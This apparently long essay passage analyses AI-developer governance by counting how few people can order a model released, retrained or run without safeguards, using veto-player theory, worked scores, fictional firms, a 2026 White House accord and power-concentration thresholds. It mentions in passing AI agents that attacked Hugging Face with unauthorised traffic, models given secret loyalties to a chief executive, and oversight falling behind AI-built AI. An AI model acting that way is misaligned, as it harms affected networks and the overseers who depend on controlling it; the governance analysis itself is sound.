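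If the present rate were 30 per cent, the original two parties could not change it at all, because any move would please one and annoy the other. The same is true of every rate between 20 and 40. If the parties had wanted 28 and 32 per cent, only the rates between those two figures would be stuck, and adding ten more parties with preferences in that range would not change that. Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players*, a book-length version of the theory, that the number of players and the distance between their preferences both matter. An extra player never makes change easier, and makes it harder only if it wants something outside the range that the others already cover.

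The order of moves matters too, according to a textbook chapter also called *Veto Players* (2013). With the tax rate at 45 per cent, if only one party could make an offer, the low-tax party would propose a rate just above 35 per cent and the high-tax party would propose 40. Inside a developer, the chief executive usually makes the proposals, so a safety committee may only be able to choose between the executive's plan and no plan.

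Preferences are much harder to observe than votes. In a critical review of this research, Ganghof (2003) notes that explanations based on vetoes seem plausible from the start, because anyone with a veto will presumably use it to protect their own interests. Researchers may therefore be tempted to explain a deadlock afterwards by assuming that somebody wanted it.

### Henisz's index of political constraint

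Witold Henisz, who studies how politics affects investment, turned the idea into a score in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth* (2000). He wanted to know how easily a government could change its policies after a company had, say, built a power station. His model puts existing policy and each player's preferred policy at random points on a line from 0 to 1. The score is 1 minus the expected range over which the players can agree on a change.

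For two or more independent players, where *n* is the number of players, his method comes to

constraint = 1 − 4 / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)).

The players' positions and existing policy make *n* + 1 points, which divide the line into *n* + 2 gaps of equal average length. All the players can agree on a change only if existing policy is at one end of these points, which has a probability of 2/(*n* + 1). The nearest player is then one gap away and will accept anything up to one gap beyond their own position, so policy can move up to two gaps, or 2/(*n* + 2) of the line on average. Multiplying this distance by the probability gives the fraction.

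- With one player, the constraint is 0. Henisz sets this value directly, because an unchecked ruler always gets the policy they want.
- With two players, it is 1 − 4/(3 × 4) = 2/3, or about 0.67.
- With three players, it is 1 − 4/(4 × 5) = 4/5, or 0.80.

A fourth player would raise the score only to 0.87. The first independent veto accounts for most of the score, and each later one adds less. Henisz also lowers the score when the same party controls several players, which is his version of absorption.

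### The winning coalition

A leader whose orders no one can veto may still depend on other people to stay in office. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow define the selectorate as everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. The winning coalition might be a few generals in a military dictatorship and about half the voters in a democracy.

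The size of the coalition affects how the leader treats everyone else. A ruler with $1 billion to spend on ten generals can give each of them $100 million. The same money split among 10 million voters is only $100 each, so the ruler would do better to spend it on roads or schools that all of them can use.

Loyalty depends on how easily a leader or a rival could find other supporters. If a ruler needs 10 supporters out of 1,000 eligible officers, an officer who defects to a rival has roughly a 1 per cent chance of joining the rival's coalition, assuming the rival chooses at random. If only 15 officers are eligible, the chance is 67 per cent. A small coalition drawn from a large pool therefore tends to stay loyal even to a bad ruler.

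The coalition a leader needs to keep the job differs from the smallest sufficient group, whose members can get an order carried out. A chief executive might be able to retrain a model alone but still need the support of several directors to stay in office. The formal rules may also misidentify whose support a leader needs, as they did in November 2023, when OpenAI's staff mattered more than its directors to Sam Altman keeping his job.

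None of these three works is about AI developers, so applying them to one is an extrapolation. No evidence yet shows that a high score would predict good conduct by a developer. A developer is also much smaller than a state, its staff can leave, and the law limits what its leaders may do. The theories are most useful for showing which details of a company's rules to ask about.

### A fictional developer

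A hypothetical developer has a chief executive, a three-person safety committee that can stop releases by majority vote, and an outside auditor who can read everything but can only report. The chief executive cannot replace the committee's members. AI agents do the technical work on the chief executive's instructions, so it can go ahead without any engineer's agreement.

| Order | Smallest sufficient group | Veto players | Constraint score |
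| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release a new model | Three (the chief executive and two committee members) | Two | 0.67 |
| Change the model's behaviour rules | One | One | 0 |
| Use an unreleased model without safeguards | One | One | 0 |

Stopping a release takes two votes on the three-person committee, so the chief executive needs two members who will let it through. The committee as a whole counts as one veto player. The chief executive can give the other two orders alone.

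This company could truthfully advertise an independent safety committee with the power to stop its products. But the committee would not stop a chief executive from making the current model favour one election candidate, or from privately using the next model to break into a rival's network.

Adding the auditor does not change any of the numbers. The effect of the auditor's report depends on who receives it. If it goes only to the chief executive, the slanted model stays in service. If it goes to the committee, and the committee can restore the old behaviour rules, the auditor and the committee together act as a check. The chief executive could still give the order alone, but it would last only until the auditor noticed it and the committee met.

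Small differences in how a rule is worded can change the count. If one committee member is ill, both of the others must vote to stop a release, so the chief executive needs the support of only one of them and the group shrinks to two. If the rule instead required two members to approve every release, the group would stay at three. An approval rule also still applies when nobody tells the committee about a release, whereas a committee that can only stop releases has to know about them first.

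The table suggests that a reformer should start by giving the existing committee a veto over the other two orders, which would raise the score of each from 0 to 0.67. Adding a second independent committee with its own veto over releases would raise the score in the top row only from 0.67 to 0.80.

Adding people who have no veto could make things worse. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, model how responsibility weakens when several people share it and none can refuse. With six people and the model's default settings, only 13 per cent of the responsibility remains enforceable. They assume, rather than derive, that the figure is 100 per cent once somebody holds a binding veto. Their claim that sharing weakens responsibility is more convincing, since six people who each sign a risk assessment can all believe that somebody else would have stopped a dangerous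 project. Sahoo and colleagues want universities and funders to create vetoes over military uses of AI research, with triggers fixed in advance, a right of appeal and protection for those who refuse.

### If the chief executive can replace the committee

Suppose the company's charter now lets the chief executive dismiss and immediately replace committee members. The smallest sufficient group for a release falls from three to one, and the score falls from 0.67 to 0. The chief executive can now give all three orders alone, although the committee still exists and votes.

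Delaying replacements would preserve some protection. If a replacement took effect only after 30 days' public notice, the group would still consist of three people for any release that could not wait a month, and outsiders would have a warning that something was wrong.

The chief executive might never have to dismiss anyone, because if 200 people are qualified for three seats, each member knows how easily they could be replaced. This is a loose use of selectorate theory, which concerns the supporters a leader needs, but the incentive is similar. The chief executive could also appoint like-minded people. The formal group would still be three, but by the absorption rule the committee would add nothing. Henisz's score of 0.67 assumes that the players' preferences are independent, which is a poor assumption when one player chooses the other.

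A strict safety expert on the committee would make little difference if the other two members usually sided with the chief executive, because the middle member decides under majority rule. If any single member could stop a release, the group would grow to four and the most cautious member would decide. Outsiders can read the voting rules in a charter, but they would have to guess the members' opinions from their careers, public statements and the times they have voted no.

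### "Who Can Say No?"

In October 2026, researchers in Sweden and Britain proposed making developers answer these questions themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the effective capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also be accountable if they fail to act when they should. This definition is stricter than the earlier definition of a check because it adds a time limit and accountability for failing to act.

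They separate technical control (whether anyone can actually monitor or stop the system) from institutional control (whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so). Their proposals concern the institutional kind. They want every developer, investor, government and major user of frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can stop a decision, and who is answerable if it goes ahead?
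- Who outside the organisation checks it, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it?

A company could easily answer all three questions with pleasant generalities, so Rosenbacke and colleagues count an answer as complete only if it contains a person's name, the date the arrangement takes effect, a number somebody else could measure, and a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested its stop may instead say so plainly. OpenAI's safety committee came fairly close to this standard when its chair testified about the two delays the committee had requested.

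The demand for a test is sensible. Without a rehearsal, the fictional committee might vote to stop a release and then discover that the release runs automatically, or that the engineer on duty takes orders only from the chief executive.

The name belongs to a decision owner, the person who makes a consequential decision and has to explain it afterwards. Before acting, the developer would write a record showing who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still undo the decision. The public would see a summary. If the owner had overridden a warning, the summary would name them but not the person who gave the warning. The same rule would cover AI agents that keep working on a standing instruction. Each would need a human owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

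Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a supervisor inside each developer, with an employee's access and pay from a pooled fund. The supervisor could stop a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set capability, and the use of autonomous agents outside an isolated environment. The evaluators from METR who work inside Anthropic have the access but cannot stop anything.

In the fictional company this would add a third veto player for powerful releases, but none for a change to the behaviour rules. The chief executive could still use an unreleased model privately as long as its agents stayed inside the isolated environment. The list deals mainly with AI that escapes control, and much less with people who misuse AI.

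Another of their proposals would help more with that danger. Each developer would publish a governance map showing who holds each of these powers and who can override them. If the map also covered behaviour rules and unrestricted internal use, readers could count the smallest sufficient group for all three orders. A developer could publish its map without waiting for a law or for competitors, and without revealing how its models work.

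The two clocks address the third question. One would show how long a developer took to build each generation of its system, and the other how long an independent team took to finish a review whose contents were fixed beforehand. If a developer built a new generation every two months and had one team that needed three months for each review, after a year it would have built six generations and finished reviewing three. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog review debt.

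They caution that the clocks do not measure safety, because a short review can be excellent and a long one useless. So each developer would also announce in advance what its reviewers must finish before the next step can begin. A delay at OpenAI shows why time matters. Its engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic from the agents that later attacked Hugging Face in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. Even a committee with every formal power could have done little in those two months, because it would not have known what to stop.

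The paper offers a good set of questions but very little evidence that answering them would make a developer safer. Its appendix lists fifty older devices, from football referees to the two keys needed to launch a nuclear missile, but only as illustrations. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in more decisions being reviewed. They also expect many companies to publish answers that are "fluent, plausible and impossible to check". A false governance map would be worse than none if it reassured people, so testing that a stop works matters more than naming the people who can order it.

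### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed commitments with President Trump in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

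*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

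The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would end up "policing each other". Trump then set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, but Stan (2026) notes in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority. The accord therefore does not make the government a veto player, whatever informal pressure the government can apply.

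By the standard of "Who Can Say No?", the accord is mostly incomplete.

| What an answer needs | What the accord provides |
| --- | --- |
| A named person | Signatures from company leaders, but no named owner for particular decisions |
| A date | None at first, then deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |
| A number | None that would show how often anyone challenged or changed a decision |
| A stop that people have used or tested | None |

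Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the dates came from a meeting with the task force in early December. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

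The auditor resembles the one in the fictional company but has a further weakness, because the developer hires it and presumably pays it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before both collapsed. An auditor that reports to a board committee is still much better than one that reports only to the chief executive, because the committee may be able to act on what it hears.

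The accord's provision on board committees can create a real check at some signatories but only a formality at others, depending on who chooses the directors. Mark Zuckerberg can replace most of Meta's directors, so the result for Meta is close to the recount above. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, so a committee of directors could oppose the chief executive with less risk of being replaced.

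The controls also cover only what models can do and whether they behave as intended, with particular attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems by accident. A model that followed an order from its developer's chief executive to favour one election candidate might pass all these tests.

Supporters of the accord can reasonably reply that oversight often begins with a weak agreement. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks examined one another through their own clearing house, and the law took over later. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn their commitments into law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but finds other governance questions unanswered.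 Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The companies could improve the accord without the government's help by specifying in writing which decisions their board committees may stop.

### When the existing state of affairs is the danger

A veto protects whatever is already happening. In the tax example, one party wanted 20 per cent and the other wanted 40, so they could not agree to move the rate from 30. The same would have been true if the 30 per cent rate had been doing serious harm. A high score on Henisz's index shows only that change is difficult, which may be good or bad depending on what is already in place.

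From 1652 a single deputy could end a session of Poland's parliament and cancel everything it had passed. The rule protected the nobility from a king who grew too powerful, but it also blocked the taxes and the army that Poland needed, and foreign powers could paralyse the country by bribing one deputy. Russia, Prussia and Austria began to divide Poland among themselves in 1772. Reformers abolished the veto in 1791, but by 1795 the three powers had taken the rest of the country.

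Something similar could happen in the fictional company after the reform suggested above, which gives the committee a veto over every change to the behaviour rules. The chief executive learns that the current rules let criminals use the model to plan attacks and wants to tighten them. Two members disagree, perhaps because they distrust the chief executive, and the dangerous rules remain in force. With AI, the status quo is often a model that millions of people are using or a group of agents already at work, so a deadlock can let the danger continue.

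Too many vetoes also encourage people to go around them. Tsebelis expected deadlock to bring down governments in parliamentary systems and to threaten the constitution in presidential ones. A frustrated chief executive of an AI developer can avoid vetoes more easily, by keeping a model internal and never asking for permission to release it.

One remedy is to make stopping easier than starting. Before a rocket launch, each station reports and a single refusal holds the countdown. Any worker on a Toyota production line may stop the line by pulling a cord. The fictional company could likewise require three people to release a model but let any one committee member suspend it. Expiry dates also make stopping easier, because an agent whose permission lapses every month will stop if the people responsible cannot agree to renew it.

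Stopping is not always safe either. By the time somebody wants to suspend a model, hospitals may depend on it, or it may be finding software flaws before attackers do. A person who can stop everything alone is also worth bribing, like the Polish deputy. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose short emergency stops that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal for the developer. In the fictional company, one member might be able to suspend a model for two days, and keeping it off longer would take two of the three.

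## Proposed danger thresholds that count people

Judging whether too few people can direct a frontier system requires a threshold as well as a count. Several writers have tried to describe when concentrated power over AI becomes dangerous. Some name a number of people, and others give a test without a number.

### Fewer than 25 people

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. The pseudonymous post appeared in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November. Its estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century. It also assumes that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. The danger depends on this second assumption because nobody can rule for long through AI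 systems that don't do what they intend.

The figure is lower for anyone who doubts either assumption. A reader might give superintelligence an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50 per cent chance of being solved if it does. The chance of a tiny group taking control in this way would then be 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23, or about 9 per cent.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. One of the two largest risks is that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, in which case the few people who end up in control may be its existing rulers. The other is that the head of a democratic government allies with a leading AI company. Each needs the other, because the politician commands the army and the police and the company has the AI systems. The alliance also means that the government, which is best able to stop the company, no longer acts as a check on it.

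Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. nonplus keeps this figure low because the company's own government would probably notice the company's growing power and could step in. The events of 2026 show that a government can stop a company, but they give less reason to think it will notice a problem on its own. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, but it apparently needed Amazon to report the problem. Anthropic also gave the public a less worrying account of its research speed than the one it kept private. A reader who thinks a company could hide its best system for a year has reason to put the figure above 8 per cent.

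These numbers are largely judgement, as nonplus admits. The ranges are wide, and they combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a guess into steps helps readers find the step they disagree with, but it adds no evidence, and small disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the result. If a route needs three things to happen and each has a 50 per cent chance, the route has a 12.5 per cent chance. At 60 per cent each, it would be 21.6 per cent, and at 40 per cent each, 6.4 per cent.

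Twenty-five isn't a safe limit either. It defines the outcome that nonplus is forecasting, and control of the future by 30 people would still be alarming. The number also means little without specifying what the people control. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Anthropic's seven founders and its four trustees total 15 people, and they already have formal control of four AI developers. They don't control the future, because they compete with one another, answer to governments and need their staff.

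Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives one reason to count people, since fewer powerholders probably means fewer value systems shaping the future. Diversity has drawbacks, but it makes moral trade possible. If one person cares most about wilderness and another cares most about historic cities, both do better when each gives way on what matters less to them. A lone ruler has nobody to trade with, though 25 people who agree about everything would be little better than one.

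### One person and an army

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups recommends that governments establish a rule that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The rule doesn't specify how many systems would be enough, and the number could be small. Past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

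Suppose ten units of combat robots would be enough for a coup. Under Forethought's rule nobody could direct more than nine, so a coup would take at least two people. A government that wanted it to take at least five would have to limit each commander to two units, because four commanders would then have only eight. In general, if a coup needs *F* units and the government wants it to need at least *k* people, each person must direct fewer than *F*/(*k* − 1) units.

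Finding *F* is harder than doing the arithmetic. *F* depends on whether other troops would resist, and it falls if the plotters can hack robots they don't command. The rule also raises a legal difficulty, because many countries put one person in lawful command of all their forces. An American president would break the rule by taking office, unless the robots refused unlawful orders or a large operation also needed somebody else's authorisation.

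Forethought also proposes that armies buy AI from several suppliers, because the rule would not work otherwise. Ten commanders with one unit each would offer no protection if one company had built a secret loyalty to its chief executive into all ten units.

### Definitions without a number

Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even when others resist. They call AI-driven concentration of power extreme if AI lets a single actor or small group gain enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, and if this becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

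Stead and Hobbs don't say how small a small group is, and the actor in their definition need not be a person. It can be a laboratory that pulls ahead of its competitors or a country whose economy far outgrows everyone else's. A company can therefore count as a single actor whether it has thousands of quarrelling employees or one owner who runs it alone. Stead and Hobbs discuss individuals when they explain how power becomes entrenched. Like Forethought, they think AI could let leaders do without the people they have relied on, including a company's board and senior executives. A shrinking group is therefore a reason to expect power to last, but the definition doesn't require one.

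The definition would work poorly as a warning, because once power meets it, no one can reverse that power. It also leaves out serious abuses. If a chief executive made a model favour one election candidate, most people would keep their political rights and voters could remove the winner at the next election. Stead and Hobbs intend their framework for comparing risks and finding places to intervene, and it suits that purpose better.

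*Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a small number of people make all the important decisions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote the profile and also worked on Forethought's coup report, came closest to giving a number in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where she spoke of "really just a handful of people".

Hadshar suggests that most of the power to get things done might go to the few companies or governments with the best AI. As AI then replaced their employees, very few people might direct what each organisation did. But seizing one institution would not be enough for what Hadshar calls extreme concentration, because no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions.

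A fictional scenario in the profile illustrates how counting votes can understate the control some members have. The US government puts all AI development under a nine-member council, and a company called Apex AI gets three of the seats, too few to pass anything alone. But the council's AI advisers all run on Apex's technology and subtly favour the company. Executives from Apex and one other company also control what information reaches the other members, and they end up steering every major decision without a majority.

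Cotra, whose essay asks whether a company could overpower nations, gives no number of people either.

| Proposal | How many people | What they would control | Can a whole company count as one actor? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 | Humanity's future | No |
| Forethought's military rule | One | Enough military AI for a coup | No |
| Stead and Hobbs | No number | Enough power to disempower a majority irreversibly | Yes |
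| 80,000 Hours | No number | All the important decisions about the future | At first, but the concern is the few people inside it |
| Cotra | No number | Power to rival a state's | Yes |

Only the military rule is written as a limit that someone could break, and it would not apply to a developer with no military customers.

### What the law counts now

None of these proposals is law. The main laws that set thresholds for AI developers or large technology companies count computation, money and users.

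| Law | What it counts | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Computation used to train a model | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| California's SB 53 | Computation, and the developer's revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations, and more than $500 million a year for the heavier duties |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Turnover or market value, and users | €7.5 billion a year in the EU or a €75 billion valuation, with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU |

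The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which ten thousand chips could perform in about a month at 400 trillion operations a second each. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Digital Markets Act counts users and turnover, which is sensible for a competition law aimed at gatekeepers, the large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach their customers.

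The other two laws use computation as a proxy for capability. The advantages are that a developer can estimate the total before training starts and can't easily hide the data centre. The number of people who can direct a model is much less stable, because an administrator could change it in an afternoon by editing a list of permissions.

But if a founder quietly took sole control of a developer's strongest model, none of the figures in the table would move.

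Some laws do count people. American tax law classifies certain companies as personal holding companies if five or fewer individuals own more than half of the stock. It treats shares owned by a person's siblings, spouse, ancestors and descendants as that person's own, so a family can't avoid the rule by dividing its holdings. A similar rule for AI developers would count Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, as one person. However, the tax rule counts only owners, so it would miss Anthropic's trustees, who can replace most of the board without owning any of the company.

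### An illustrative threshold

Parts of these proposals can be combined into a threshold for developers. The version here is only an illustration, and its cut-offs are guesses. It applies to one order at a time, such as an order to run an unreleased model without safeguards. The order crosses the threshold if all of the following are true:

- The developer's best system, released or not, is at least six months ahead of anything a competitor or a government can use. The months are months of progress at the pace of 2024 and 2025, so a three-month lead counts as six if research now moves twice as fast.
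- Five people or fewer are enough to get the order carried out, with close relatives counting as one.
- No working check covers the order.

A working check must meet a stricter standard than the checks described so far. The people who carry it out must learn of the order in time to prevent most of the harm, and the people giving the order must be unable to dismiss them. The check must also have stopped something in the past year or passed a test that outsiders watched.

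The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* suggests meeting these conditions by requiring several parties to authorise any consequential action, and by using audits that would reveal when somebody had captured an institution. Joint authorisation would increase the number of people needed for an order, while audits would provide the information that a check depends on. Forethought adds that a developer's information security should hold even against its own senior executives, who could otherwise bypass both.

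The limit of five is a compromise. A limit of one would not flag a chief executive acting with a loyal deputy, while a limit of 25 would flag any company whose board could approve the order by itself.

### Two invented developers

Alder and Birch are imaginary developers in the same market. Alder has 60 per cent of sales, Birch has 5 per cent, and the other two firms have 25 and 10 per cent. The HHI is 4,350, of which Alder contributes 3,600 and Birch 25. A competition authority would therefore have good reason to watch Alder but almost none to watch Birch.

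| | Alder | Birch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market share | 60 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Fewest people who can run an unreleased model without safeguards | Six | One |
| Working check on that order | An outside inspector | None |
| Lead over everyone else | None | Three months, worth 7.5 months at the old pace |
| Over the threshold? | No | Yes |

At Alder, the order needs the agreement of the chief executive, the head of security and four of the seven members of a safety board that neither of them appoints. The inspector reads the usage logs every day and suspended a project in March. Birch's owner is also its chief executive, and AI agents do the technical work. Birch's safety committee can stop a release but has no say over internal use, and its auditor reports only to the owner. Birch's research runs at 2.5 times the old pace, so a lead of three months counts as 7.5 months.

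If Alder held the same lead instead, it would still be under the threshold, but its position could weaken without anyone giving an order. With two empty seats on the safety board, three votes would make a majority and five people would be enough. Only the inspector would then keep Alder below the threshold, and Alder would cross it if the inspector also resigned.

Birch would drop below the threshold as soon as it lost its lead, even though its owner could still order that the public model favour one election candidate. The harm from that order depends on how many people use the model, so market share matters again here as a measure of how far the abuse would spread. At a company with Alder's share of users, the same order would reach twelve times as many people as at Birch. For orders that work through a public product, a number of users would therefore be a better condition than a lead,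 and the 45 million in the Digital Markets Act is one place to start.

Birch could get below the threshold without giving up its lead. It would have to let its committee stop internal projects, have the auditor report to the committee, prevent the owner from dismissing either, and test the arrangement in front of outsiders. These changes might take a few weeks. By contrast, a developer that wants to stay below a computation threshold has to train its model with less computing power, whoever controls it.

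Only an evaluator with access to several developers' unreleased models could estimate the lead, and METR had roughly this kind of access at four companies earlier in 2026. For the other measurements, a regulator could follow the two EU laws, which presume that a company over the threshold is covered but let it argue otherwise. Until the developer proved otherwise, the regulator would assume that one person could give the order and that no working check existed. Alder could cite the project its inspector suspended in March as evidence of a working check. If Birch refused to disclose anything, the regulator would keep its assumption, which is correct in Birch's case.

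## Objections to counting people instead of firms

The threshold in the previous section flags a hypothetical developer with 5 per cent of its market and clears one with 60 per cent. Many people who worry about powerful companies would find that perverse. Others doubt that anyone can count the right people, or that control by more people is safer.

### A new leader would face the same incentives

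Critics of large companies argue that the danger comes from how a company makes its money. A company keeps its wealth, its lobbyists and its need for revenue even if its leader leaves, or if six leaders have to agree instead of one. The Financial Times' *AI companies are just companies* states this view most bluntly, predicting that companies will choose profit over their principles whenever the two conflict. Even Common Dreams' *Don't Fear AI—Fear the CEOs Behind the Curtain* (2026), whose headline blames individuals, asks readers to examine the industry's "institutional logic".

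In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) applies the argument to two open letters from July 2026. In one, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta called for wider use of models that anyone can download and modify. In the other, employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to slow down. Scott thinks both proposals would entrench the industry. The first would spread its models through the whole economy, and the second could make a few companies indispensable to writing the rules.

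The absorption rule makes this objection stronger. If ten directors all want next year's revenue, they will approve anything that one of them would have approved alone.

But profit can't explain every order, and in two cases it made a difference who was in charge. Elon Musk had Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilization changed overnight to low fertility rates, and it is hard to see what shareholders gained from that. Anthropic's leaders lost a large customer by refusing to drop two limits on military use, while competitors with similar incentives accepted the business.

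The structure these critics want to change includes the rules that put a few people in charge. In *Who Will Control AI?*, written for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, Renta (2025) describes a double threat from the monopoly power of technology companies and from the few individuals who control them. In 2024 Delaware passed a law letting large early investors hold special rights over boards. In 2025, after Musk and Mark Zuckerberg threatened to incorporate their companies elsewhere, the state made it easier for insiders to escape scrutiny over deals in which they have a personal interest. Texas now lets companies block lawsuits from shareholders without large stakes.

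The objection is right that the count misses some dangers. A developer with excellent checks might still release a risky model because everyone there wants the revenue, and counting the people in control would not reveal that danger.

### Governments, rivals and suppliers

A chief executive with sole control of a frontier system is still subject to the police and the courts. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Suppliers of computing power could also cut off access, and a rival's experts might recognise an abuse. Because of restraints like these, nonplus gives only about 8 per cent to the routes that involve a company's leader alone.

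Outside checks work only if the outsiders hear about an order in time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), criticizes developers for disclosing only voluntarily and sporadically how much of their research they have delegated to AI, and for each using its own measures. METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic uses for safety, but that check was dropped partway through its assessment.

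Officials who know about a problem may also fail to act. One reason is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate the agency that oversees it. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, regulators know less than companies do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. Regulators can also lack the nerve to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest power, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

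Outside restraints could also weaken as AI improves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a company at the frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. Forethought's warning about secret loyalties would also apply to the police and the army if they used that company's models.

This objection doesn't defeat the measure, because the definition of a check already includes outsiders. But anyone using the measure has to ask, for each order, which outsider would find out. If an executive secretly made a model favour one election candidate, the government, rivals and suppliers would keep their powers but wouldn't know to use them.

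### Signatures that mean nothing

A developer that learns regulators prefer five approvals to one can easily find five people to approve its decisions, but they may not judge independently. Some may sign whatever they are given, and others may owe their careers to the founder. A retired founder with no title might still make the decision by phone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* gives a humorous example in which 90 per cent of a population takes its opinions from one guru, so a headcount makes the guru's opinion look like a broad consensus.

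A developer can truthfully report that an order needs five signatures whether or not the signatories decide independently. Suppose each signatory has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to an abusive order. If all five decide independently, the chance that they all sign is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. If the founder wants the order and three of the five do whatever the founder asks, the chance rises to 4 per cent, because only the other two could refuse. If all five obey the founder, the order always goes through.

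Investigators can look for this kind of dependence. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask who can fire a supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They cite NASA, where a separate team with its own managers and budget checks any software whose failure could endanger astronauts. If the same patron can dismiss all the signatories, a regulator could count them as one person, as American tax law does with close relatives.

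Informal influence is harder to find in documents, but a test might reveal it. Pistillo and colleagues suggest mixing deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents with real ones and reporting how many the human approvers reject. American airport screeners already see fake weapons in their live X-ray images, and medical laboratories have to analyse samples for which inspectors already know the correct results. A board could similarly send signatories a false order in the chief executive's name. The signatories would probably perform better than they normally do, because people are more careful when they suspect a test.

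The most serious practical objection is that developers have a strong incentive to exaggerate the number of independent people involved, so outsiders should treat any figure a developer publishes as a maximum.

### Wider access and the unilateralist's curse

Giving more people a dangerous model also gives more people the chance to misuse it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that letting more people act independently can increase the risk of harm even when everyone means well. They imagine a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. Each member estimates whether the action would do more good than harm, and the estimates contain random errors. A harmful action goes ahead if even one member wrongly judges it to be beneficial, which is more likely in a larger group.

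*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024), which reports eight experiments on decisions of this kind, gives a real example. One team of researchers synthesised horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its genome. Other scientists might have held back because of the biosecurity risk, but their restraint could not keep the genome secret.

If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of acting badly, whether from malice or by mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is

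1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1 per cent, this comes to 4.9 per cent for 5 people and 63 per cent for 100. If two people must act together, the chance that exactly one is willing no longer matters, so it comes off the total:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

For 100 people that is 1 − 0.366 − 0.370, or about 26 per cent. For 5 people it is 0.1 per cent.

| People with access | Anyone can act alone | Two must agree | Three must agree |
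| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.9 per cent | 0.1 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| 100 | 63 per cent | 26 per cent | 8 per cent |

The risk of misuse rises with the number of people who have access and falls with the number who must agree before a dangerous use. The size of the smallest sufficient group is the number who must agree. A developer worried about misuse can keep access narrow and still require several people to approve each dangerous use.

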